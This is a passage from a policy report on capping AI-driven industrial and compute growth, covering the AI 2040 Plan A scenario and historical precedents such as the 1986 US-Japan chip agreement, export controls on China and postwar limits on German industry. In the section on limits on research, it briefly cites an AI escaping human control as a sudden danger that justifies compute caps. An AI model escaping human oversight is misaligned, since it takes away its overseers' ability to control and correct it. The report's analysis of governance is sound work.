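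Companies could operate AI-run industry only in special economic zones, which all the parties would monitor. AI 2040 Plan A proposes these controls because small differences in growth soon become large differences in power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times as high after ten years.

### How much growth the cap allows

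The cap still allows very fast growth. The scenario lets production of chips and robots quadruple each year, a looser limit than Kokotajlo's one doubling. Total output grows more slowly, presumably because power plants and buildings take longer to add. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* puts the plan's projected growth at 50% for 2032, while Rodriguez and Cox report about 85% by 2032–33. According to a footnote in the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid jobs.

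Binder has estimated how fast an automated economy could grow without any cap. These estimates allow only an approximate comparison, because they measure physical output rather than GDP.

| Case | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 2032 | 50% | 21 months |
| Plan A, average for the 2030s | 70% | 16 months |
| Plan A, 2032–33 | 85% | 14 months |
| Plan A's maximum | 100% | 12 months |
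| Binder, present methods and factory hours | 78% | 14 months |
| Binder, factories running round the clock | 120% | 11 months |
| Binder, production redesigned for robots | 180–700% | 4–8 months |

Plan A would therefore do little to slow the first industrial explosion that Binder describes, because that economy would double only about once a year even without the cap. The cap would matter later, once better technology made faster growth possible. An economy doubling every six months would be about 1,000 times larger after five years, compared with 32 times under the cap. A fixed quota on new factories or chips would slow growth far more, because Plan A would still allow exponential growth.

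Better software would weaken this cap, as it would any limit on chips. Alexander estimates that the price of AI output falls about 40-fold a year. The plan therefore also restricts improvements in algorithms. It would require companies to publish their AI research, partly because a company has less reason to rush towards a discovery that its rivals can copy.

Several economists and AI researchers doubt the growth figures. According to Windfall Trust, the economic model leaves out most of the friction that slows the spread of new technology. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both the 50% growth and the idea that permit sales alone could pay for a much larger welfare state. The dividend looks optimistic. It rises 64-fold, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, while output growing at 85% a year would rise less than fourfold. Most of the increase must come from the plan's assumption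 that prices collapse. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI likes the plan for the fast growth that others find implausible, and calls it the most accelerationist plan that anybody has set out in detail.

### When the cap would reach phones and laptops

At first the cap would apply only to specialised AI chips. Ordinary devices are a poor substitute because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly. The largest training run spread across many sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model's training run, and it used specialised AI chips. AI 2040 Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could gather in secret.

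That would change if factories made many more devices. Plan A suggests acting when consumer hardware production is on course to reach about twice today's level. Governments could then bring phones and laptops under cap-and-trade, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or cap the old designs and leave the redesigned ones unlimited. Buyers would pay more for a capped device but wouldn't need a licence.

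At current growth rates, production would reach that threshold in the mid-2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten. But in an economy that doubles every year, device makers could reach it in one year. Chip designers usually need more than a year to release a new product, so governments would have to order the redesign before the boom began.

### Breakdown and secret projects

Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

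The main worry in "AI 2040 Plan A" is that the deal will break down. One author estimates a 50% chance that it would collapse or seriously weaken in its first ten years. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, until the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

If the deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Countries would have gone on building data centres, so a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before the deal. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this extra capacity "dry tinder". AI 2040 Plan A proposes building new data centres where the other side could easily attack them, with American ones in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own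 exposed centres before its rival could seize them, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before.

Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. He points out that a nuclear submarine can survive a first strike, so its owner can wait. A government with a vulnerable data centre might feel it had to act at once, even on a false alarm. Canada and Mongolia might also refuse to host such targets. An industrial explosion would add another problem, because a country that lost its data centres would still have the robots and factories that built them. With 80 million robots, the United States could replace the buildings much faster than it can today, although new chips would take longer.

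AI 2040 Plan A raises a second concern, that a secret project could use chips that inspectors never found. The paper calculates that a government that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. One author nevertheless puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the official ones at about 20%.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, offers a less reassuring calculation. If the computing needed for a given level of AI halves every eight months, a project with 1% of the leader's chips could match a paused leader in about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, with fewer people working on algorithms and fewer chips available for experiments. The leaders in Plan A would also keep adding chips. But the plan requires them to publish much of what they learn, which a secret project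 could also use. The estimate of a decade depends heavily on the official projects making only slow progress in algorithms.

### Rationing chips or dismantling the industry

Governments willing to inspect every AI data centre might also be willing to close the factories that supply them. The AI Futures Project describes an alternative called "Plan S", an almost complete pause with no fixed end. A stricter version of Plan S would dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips.

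The large advantage of dismantling over rationing is that anyone who later broke the agreement would have to rebuild an industry before racing ahead. The world's computing power would shrink as old chips wore out, whereas under Plan A it grows every year. Plan S as the group wrote it would let chip factories keep expanding slowly, which one reader argued is a mistake because decades of better and cheaper chips would make any later race much faster. Dismantling would cause a stock market crash and require expensive compensation, but one participant in the online discussion of the plan guessed that the loss might be no more than twice as large as under Plan A.

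However, a secret stock of chips matters more when nobody else has any. A hidden project with 100,000 H100s would have 0.002% of the computing power that the scenario gives the United States in 2032. In a world that had given up advanced chips, the same project might be the most powerful on Earth. A long halt also gives up the income that would persuade countries to stay in the agreement and deprives safety researchers of advanced AI systems to study and work with. Alexander adds that chips and algorithms keep improving outside any agreement. Nobody could verify a ban if the computers a university can afford could one day train dangerous AI.

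Dismantling would clearly slow industry more than Plan A would, because an automated economy could not keep adding AI workers without new chips, whereas Plan A would let that economy double every year. The choice is close if the goal is only to slow AI, and at least one participant in the discussion thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better.

### Would some country refuse?

Binder's main objection, which applies to every limit on automation, is that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but stopping it would be very hard, because companies could build an automated economy almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, which would get the windfall. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed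 on a ban, they would have to stop everyone else from buying robots and AI systems abroad or building their own. Countries would always be tempted to allow the robots, because doing so would make them far richer within a few years, and Binder concludes that someone would.

Plan A deals with the first two steps by applying national rules in both countries at once. For other countries, it relies on control of chips and on incentives. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems, a share of computing power and a share of the wealth. They would be something like observers, without a full vote. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten AI companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

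These terms partly answer Binder's objection. Binder imagines a country giving up automation while its neighbours get rich, but members of Plan A would get rich too. A country that left and used the production methods Binder first considers would double its output every 14 months, no faster than members are allowed to grow, so it would have little to gain from leaving.

The temptation would grow as technology improved. If a holdout started with 1% of world output and doubled its output every six months, while everyone else's doubled once a year, its economy would overtake the rest of the world's in less than seven years. The holdout would need AI chips from outside the agreement, which would be very difficult to get at first and easier after a decade of robot-assisted engineering. Denying it robots would be harder, since Binder notes that they use much the same parts as cars, and many countries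 make cars.

Friedman disputes the scenario's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", because he thinks it assumes away a second set of political conflicts. Countries such as India or Brazil might not accept a limit on their growth set mainly by the United States and China, or trust those two powers to keep sharing the proceeds. Either power could also decide that it would do better outside the agreement, and no offer could rule that out.

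Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint on AI than about restraint in general. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, it makes sense to race, but a country that expects its rival to hold back has a strong reason to do the same. This is a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. An ordinary arms race is a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Limits on industrial growth look more like a prisoner's dilemma, because building factories faster does not expose the builder to anything like a 50% risk of extinction. Attaching a growth cap to an AI agreement might make the cap somewhat more stable, but governments would be tempted to keep the limits on superintelligence and quietly drop those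 on factories.

### Who would hold the power?

Critics of Plan A have compared its chip rules to a "global panopticon". Krier makes the more measured argument that many years of central control over computing power and research would leave too little room to experiment.

Alexander replies that governments already regulate many industries this way. American factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax must register, accept inspections and sell only to approved pharmacies, and nobody thinks this has turned the country into a surveillance state. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and most people would never deal with the inspectors. Alexander guesses that the rules would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check who their customers were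 and how securely those customers stored the chips, and there was little public protest.

Alexander's second reply is that the alternative to Plan A also concentrates power. If one company wins the AI race, it could end up with most of the income that now goes to workers, and its government might merge with it or seize it. Plan A aims for 10 to 15 companies with similar technology, so that none could dominate the rest.

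Alexander concedes that the plan would restrict some freedoms. After 2030 it would ban the training of new "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A government might adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as this ban, and leave out the requirement to share research. The comparison with medicines also has a weakness. He admits that the drug rules sometimes cause crippling shortages, and a shortage of permits to use AI and robots would affect the whole economy.

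Carlsmith argues that restraining AI could concentrate power but could also help prevent that, and leaves open which effect is larger. Within one country, a regulator can stop dangerous projects without owning any AI, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Rival countries have no neutral body that both would trust with their secrets, so restraint could push them towards a single joint project, or towards one country using military superiority to impose the rules. Carlsmith also warns that monitoring every small group that works on algorithms would require far more frightening surveillance than monitoring chips. However, unrestrained AI could concentrate power as well, and a slower pace would give societies time to build protections, such as rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

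Alexander's reply works well for the inspections but less well for the permits. In the scenario, governments limit the computing power and robots the economy may use, sell the permits, and pay an income to the population, 92% of whom have no job. A state funded by permit sales would not depend on taxpayers, so Binder's worry about unaccountable rulers would apply unless citizens had a legal right to this income that officials could not withdraw.

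### Limits on research alone

Governments could start with something narrower than an international cap on all computing power. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international efforts to control the speed of automated AI research. A week later AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written by the team behind Plan A, offered some tentative ideas for American rules.

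"AI 2040 Plan A" mainly suggests limiting how companies divide their computing power. At least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving about 5% for making AI more capable. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish almost everything they did with the 25%. A company that secretly used that share to build better AI would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures.

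Another option is to bar companies from using AI models less than nine months old for AI research. "AI 2040 Plan A" favors extending the rules to other countries later, but argues that they would be useful even if China didn't join. Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models, so slower American progress would slow China too.

The Substack writer felipecalerof makes a more detailed case for limiting research in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. Final training runs use only about 10% of the computing power that companies devote to research and development, so a limit on training leaves most research untouched. The proposal combines a fixed cap on each company's total research computing, a tax below the cap that rises with use, and a separate cap on single training runs in case a company evades the other two. The cap on total computing is for dangers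 that could appear suddenly, such as an AI escaping human control, while the tax is for harms that increase gradually and lets the most valuable research continue.

The proposal also says that a short pause might achieve little, because chips and algorithms improve while companies wait, and progress speeds up when the pause ends. A limit that rises slowly would give people more time at the stage when they can learn most about the danger.

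The same writer doubts that permits suit computing as well as they suit pollution. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a computing operation used to develop the most advanced AI is more dangerous than one used by a small start-up. Permits are better suited to limiting energy use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) takes this approach, aiming to reward efficient AI so that universities and smaller companies can afford to compete. Permits should also suit a limit on industrial growth, because a chip that runs a robot adds about the same amount of labour whoever owns it.

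Limits on research would slow the software loop but not the construction of factories. Under the 70% rule, an AI company could meet its quota by running robots for manufacturers, and might move computing power from research into industry. The Substack proposal would partly address this with a tax on the use of highly capable AI, intended to slow job losses. Its author acknowledges that the tax would become less effective as AI becomes more useful and companies are willing to pay more for it.

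## Chip output restricted in practice: Japan in the 1980s and China today

Governments have held back chipmaking before, though nobody has tried a worldwide limit. In 1987 Japan's trade ministry told the country's memory-chip makers to produce less. Since 2022 the United States, joined by the Netherlands and Japan, has tried to keep China from buying the machines it needs to make the most advanced chips.

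### The 1986 agreement on memory chips

In the early 1980s Japanese companies took over the market for DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. According to the Cato Institute, the share of the US DRAM market held by American companies that made chips for sale fell from 100% in 1975 to 5% in 1986. Japanese firms spent about 28% of their sales on new plant and equipment, against 16% for American firms, and kept building through recessions, according to the economist Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Irwin writes that when prices collapsed in 1985, American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping, which means selling abroad below a fair price. The US Commerce Department agreed and set provisional duties averaging about 40% on the newer DRAM chips. Japan negotiated a settlement to avoid the duties.

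Under the Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986, Japanese companies reported their costs, and the Commerce Department used the figures to set a minimum US price for each company every quarter. Japan also agreed to monitor its companies' prices in other countries. In a secret side letter, Japan acknowledged that the American industry expected foreign companies to win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

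The agreement contained no production quota. But Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) now had to raise prices, and the only method it knew was to reduce supply. In February 1987 it advised companies to cut their DRAM output by 10%.

MITI had no legal power to order the cut. It published quarterly forecasts of demand and urged companies to match their production to them. It also made exporters report their prices, with up to six months in prison for false reports, and required a licence for any shipment worth more than 50,000 yen, down from a million. Licences took from a couple of weeks to several months. MITI said the delays were purely administrative, but Irwin notes that companies that ignored its advice could face unexpected delays.

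At first many companies ignored the minimum price. Traders bought cheap Japanese chips elsewhere in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip made each trip worth more than $40,000. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki Electric into selling DRAM in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators.

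The following month President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million to dumping in other countries and $165 million to slow progress in opening the Japanese market. Japanese companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely, and some MITI officials reportedly welcomed the tariffs as an argument. By November the United States had lifted the tariffs that punished dumping.

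The companies therefore cut chip output only after a foreign government threatened something they valued more than the extra chip sales. Reagan could make that threat because the same companies also sold computers and televisions to Americans. A worldwide cap would need a comparable threat against every producing country, including the United States.

### Prices rose, and South Korea gained

The price of a DRAM chip usually falls quickly after its introduction, but the price of the 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes the increase to booming demand for computers and to the production cuts, which had also discouraged investment in new capacity. Singapore's government complained that its electronics companies were waiting up to three months for chips that used to arrive in four to six weeks.

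The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, but their price didn't jump. American companies still made them, and Japan had a much smaller share of the market. Restricting some producers raises prices much less when others can make up the lost output, so a cap would have to cover nearly all the plants capable of making AI chips.

A single 10% cut in the output of an industry that doubles every year would delay its growth by only about eight weeks. MITI issued its guidance to end a glut, but a cap meant to slow an industrial explosion would have to keep holding output down as capacity grew.

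Japanese chipmakers benefited greatly from the restriction, earning about $1.2 billion in 1988 from one-megabit DRAM alone. The price floor did not apply within Japan. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) points out that this gave Japanese companies that used chips an advantage over foreign rivals. Higher prices also helped the South Korean firms Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai enter the market sooner. By 1992 the American chipmaker Micron was accusing them of dumping as well.

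Micron and Texas Instruments were the main American winners, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. No American company that had left the DRAM business came back. Several computer and chip companies planned a joint DRAM manufacturer, but the plan collapsed in 1990 because too few big buyers would commit money or orders.

The minimum prices raised costs for American computer makers, who took more than two years to organise against them. The heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group in 1989, and the American and Japanese governments dropped the minimum prices when they renewed the agreement in 1991. A cap on AI chips would probably meet stronger opposition sooner, because the buyers include some of the world's richest companies.

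The US-Japan chip agreement is weak evidence about whether rivals could limit chips for safety. Japan was an American ally and depended on the US market. Governments trying to slow an industrial explosion would also have to make chips scarce on purpose, which neither the US nor Japan set out to do. When MITI told companies to cut output, the American industry association objected that the ministry was creating "artificial shortages".

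### The ruling under world trade rules

The European Community objected to the arrangement because of Japan's control of export prices outside the United States. It complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization existed. Japan replied that MITI had only made requests and that companies had limited their exports in their own interest.

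The panel rejected this defence in GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988). Article XI of the treaty forbids governments to restrict exports except through duties, taxes or charges, and it covers "measures" of any legal status. The panel asked whether companies had good reason to comply and whether the system depended on government action, and found that both were true. MITI knew every company's costs and prices, repeated its requests until companies obeyed, and used its forecasts to bring production down. The panel concluded that the lack of a binding order was a difference "in form rather than substance".

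*Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that in March 1989 Japan told GATT it would collect export prices only after the chips had left the country. By then chip prices were high and the American tariffs for dumping were gone, so the GATT ruling came too late to change much.

Informal guidance would therefore not protect a chip cap from a legal challenge. The panel objected to restrictions on exports, so a limit on total production that treated domestic and foreign buyers alike might be easier to defend. Enforcing that limit by delaying export licences, however, would repeat what MITI did.

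### How the controls on China work

US controls that began in October 2022 restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export restricted items. Officials review applications for the most sensitive items with a "presumption of denial", so they normally refuse them.

Under the American "foreign direct product rule", a chip or machine made abroad can also need an American licence if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment, as almost every advanced fab does. In December 2024 BIS extended this approach with new rules on foreign-made products (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025). A Taiwanese factory therefore can't avoid the controls by shipping directly to China.

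Restrictions on servicing affect machines that Chinese companies already own. Chipmaking tools need spare parts, software updates and regular maintenance by engineers who know them. Since 2022 Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment isn't American. A complete ban on servicing could reduce output within months, whereas a ban on new sales only limits expansion.

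The Netherlands has the strongest position because ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to sell one to China. Japan requires export licences for other essential equipment. Without EUV machines, SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with older machines. Eastland (2026), in *是时候重估中芯国际了* ("Time to Revalue SMIC"), notes that this makes advanced chips expensive to make and leaves little profit. Epoch AI expects China to have its own replacement for EUV only after 2030. Until then, SMIC probably can't go beyond the equivalent of 5-nanometre technology.

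The export controls on China are the most encouraging evidence that a worldwide cap could work. China is rich, determined and full of engineers, but after years of trying it still can't replace a machine made by one company, ASML. However, the controls required three governments to agree, and all of them wanted to preserve an advantage over China. Under a cap, they would have to ask ASML to limit sales to their own chipmakers as well.

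### The rules of 2026

In January 2026 the United States loosened one of the controls. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. For each type of chip, it can ship China no more than half as many as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

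The Chinese buyer must keep the chips secure, check who its customers are and keep out prohibited users. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and five other countries. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory tests the chips, or a sample of them, to confirm that they match the licence application. A 25% import duty accompanied the rule and can apply to chips imported from Taiwan for testing (Covington, 2026).

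The 50% limit resembles a quota, but it rises with American sales. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell 500,000 to China, so the rule doesn't cap total production. Still, the rule shows that officials can write volume limits, customer checks and laboratory tests into an ordinary export licence, and a government enforcing a fixed cap could copy this approach.

Laboratory tests can show what a chip does before export, but not who uses it afterwards. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls provide no way to verify how a chip is used after it is sold, detect its diversion through other countries or stop a customer from renting equivalent computing power abroad.

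BIS tried to close some of these gaps with later rules in 2026. In May it confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licences wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a November rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion.

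Countries also bargain with these controls. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. According to Squire Patton Boggs, China in exchange suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. A chip cap would be unreliable if either country could trade it away in a dispute over metals.

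### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output will rise from 4.5 million chips to 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful. Huawei's 2026 output would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

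A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the main obstacle. Epoch AI breaks down its estimate for 2026 by the type of memory that Huawei probably uses.

| Ascend model | Probable memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the total depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

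SMIC's production is also slow and wasteful. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC with comparable technology. An Ascend processor takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for a similar chip at TSMC. SMIC's newest process fits in more transistors than earlier ones, but Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a phone chip made with it remains much less efficient than foreign rivals.

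Analysts disagree about how much SMIC's capacity matters. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Both could be right, because Huawei has enough wafers only if other customers get fewer than they need.

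It is much harder to say what China would have made without the controls. The gap with Nvidia exaggerates the controls' effect, because Nvidia was already far ahead before 2022. Access to EUV would probably have helped a good deal, since TSMC fits about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area. Foreign HBM would have removed the worst shortage. But if China had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips, it would have had less reason to buy Huawei's.

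Chinese chipmakers have gained customers at home. In the first half of 2026 Huawei had 28% of China's market for AI chips in data centres and Nvidia had 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share had fallen to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 34% figure unless the two measure different things. SMIC's third-quarter revenue was 34% higher than a year earlier, and its factories were running at 97% of capacity. But most of its business is in older types of chip, so these figures are weak evidence about AI processors.

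Opinions differ on how long the controls will work. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, argues for keeping them because Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. It expects the gap between their best chips to grow from fivefold to seventeenfold by 2027. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also projects that Huawei's production will shrink relative to Nvidia's, but notes that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. The evidence so far supports CFR's view for this decade but doesn't show what will happen afterward.

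### Stockpiles and smuggling

Huawei prepared for the shortage by stockpiling more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), which it obtained from TSMC by getting around the controls, according to The Decoder. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.45 million chips, slightly more than Huawei's estimated shipments in 2024 and 2025 combined. Much of what looked like domestic production therefore relied on Taiwanese dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei's foreign stockpile to run out in 2026.

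Smugglers also bring finished chips into China. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* describes an American case, unsealed in December 2025, that involved $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. At the price of an H100, that is about 5,000 chips, or at most 5% of the 100,000 or more that MIRI's team thinks have reached China. On the day the case was unsealed, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China legally.

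Stockpiling would be an even bigger problem for a worldwide cap, because negotiations would give everyone a warning. Companies that expected a limit would order as many chips and machines as they could before it took effect. Governments could count purchases from the day talks began and deduct them from later quotas. Smugglers, however, would have fewer places to buy chips if inspectors tracked every new one. Today they can buy from any country where sales are legal.

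### Slowing one country while others expand

The controls on China mostly change where new computing power goes, so they would probably do little to slow an industrial explosion overall. They aren't designed to reduce the world's supply of chips, and they probably don't reduce it much, because TSMC can make chips for other customers with the capacity that Chinese buyers would have used. The January rule also requires exporters to put American customers first.

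It also gives China a strong reason to build a separate supply chain, which would make a later cap harder to enforce. Once China could make its own lithography machines, inspectors could no longer rely on ASML's sales records, and the Dutch government could no longer stop a Chinese expansion by itself.

If a leading chipmaker stays ahead by continuing to grow, a cap on its output would let a rival that refused to join the cap catch up. If Nvidia's output stayed at the equivalent of 23 million H100s a year and Huawei's doubled annually from 880,000, Huawei would catch up in less than five years. It would take about eleven years if Huawei's output grew by only a third a year, the rate at which SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to add advanced capacity.

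## Ceilings on power plants and heavy industry: occupied Germany and modern China

A limit on chips does not restrict the building of steelworks, smelters and power stations. Governments that wanted to slow a whole automated economy could instead cap something nearly every factory needs, such as steel or electricity. The four powers occupying Germany after the Second World War tried this, and China now caps parts of its heavy industry.

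### The 1946 plan for German industry

In March 1946 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which each occupied a zone of Germany, agreed on how much industry the country could keep. They wanted to take surplus factories as reparations for war damage and to end Germany's ability to make war. The American military government, OMGUS, printed the plan in *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender*.

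Steelworks could keep enough capacity to make 7.5 million tonnes a year, 39% of what Germany had produced in 1936, but could make only 5.8 million tonnes a year unless the four powers approved more. Machine tool makers could keep 11.4% of their 1938 capacity. Power stations could keep 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity. The plan banned aircraft, sea-going ships and aluminium smelting, but left furniture, bicycles and building materials free to grow. Coal mines were to produce as much as they could, partly for export. Overall, the planners expected industry to fall to 50–55% of its 1938 level.

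The planners worked out some of these numbers from an allowance per person. Germans were to live no better than the average European, which meant, for example, 1.7 pairs of shoes a year for each of 66.5 million people. The planners also limited production of large generators and transformers, which power stations need, to 30% of the 1938 level, so Germany would have struggled to build capacity beyond the electricity ceiling.

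The Allies enforced the ceilings by dismantling factories. Officials had to count the capacity in each branch of industry and list the surplus plants. Crews would then remove the machinery and ship it to countries that Germany had attacked. The planners wanted Germany to keep its older steelworks where possible, so crews would dismantle the modern ones first. Because the Allies had armies in every zone, they didn't need permission to inspect a factory.

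Most of the ceilings were less strict than they look. General Lucius Clay, the deputy American governor, stressed that the plan was meant to start reparations early, not to limit production, according to a March 1946 telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. He made an exception for disarmament measures such as the steel limit. Many of the other figures were therefore estimates of what Germany could spare, not permanent quotas.

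The Allies at first intended to close 1,636 factories in the British and American zones. By 1950 they had removed equipment from 706 plants in the west and cut steel capacity by 6.7 million tonnes, according to the Fandom wiki article *Morgenthau Plan*. Other countries used some of that machinery, so dismantling reduced the world's capacity by less than it reduced Germany's.

### Why the Allies relaxed the limits

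The original ceilings lasted 17 months. In August 1947 the United States and Britain, which had merged their zones, adopted much higher ceilings. The table compares the two plans, using the text of the *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947) in GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents.

| Ceiling | March 1946, all Germany | August 1947, US and British zones only |
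|---|---|---|
| Steel output a year | 5.8 million tonnes | 10.7 million tonnes |
| Machine tools a year | 74 million marks | 170 million marks |
| Cars a year | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Power stations | 9 GW | Nearly all existing plants |
| Industry as a whole | 50–55% of 1938 | About the 1936 level |

Cost was a large part of the reason. By the end of June 1946 the United States had supplied 726,000 tonnes of food to its zone. The merged zones had imported food even before the war, and they now held at least six million more people than in 1936. They needed about $2 billion worth of imports a year and had to export goods to pay for them. But metals, machinery and chemicals had made up two-thirds of the region's exports before the war, and the Allies had cut those industries hardest. To make up the difference, exporters would have had to sell about 90% more of everything else.

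The 1946 ceilings were also inconsistent with one another. American and British officials calculated that 5.8 million tonnes of steel was too little even for the shrunken industry that the first plan allowed. A modern planner could catch such mistakes in advance with input-output tables like the ones Binder uses. The plan also assumed that the four zones would trade as one economy, but the economic boundaries between them were almost airtight. The rest of Europe needed German goods for its recovery.

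In 1949 the western powers set a steel limit of 11.1 million tonnes and, in the Petersberg Agreement that November, spared many of the plants still awaiting demolition. By 1951 they had dropped the limits on aluminium and civilian machine tools, and they wanted German steel for their own rearmament. The steel ceiling ended in 1952, when the new European Coal and Steel Community began supervising the industry.

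The Allies could inspect and dismantle almost anything in their own zones, which is more power than any treaty is likely to provide. They gave up the limits because they no longer wanted the result. A government that capped its own automated factories would bear the cost even more directly, because its own country would lose the income.

### China's limits on aluminium and steel

China's ceiling on aluminium has lasted much longer. A smelter makes the metal by passing a strong electric current through refined ore. Each tonne takes 14 to 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity (Moezbar and Hasan, 2026, *Indonesia's aluminium downstream*), which is more than an average American home uses in a year. *As China nears peak aluminium production, what next?* (Home, 2025) reports that Chinese output grew from four million tonnes in 2004 to 43 million in 2024.

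By 2017 companies were building so many smelters that they were straining the power system, and the government capped national capacity at 45 million tonnes a year. Officials halted 11.6 million tonnes of illegal or non-compliant capacity by the end of that year, according to Reuters (2026). Since then, anyone who builds a new smelter has had to close an old one of the same capacity. Companies can buy capacity quotas from one another. In 2023 an analyst told S&P Global, a market data company, that the high price of these quotas was making new smelters more expensive.

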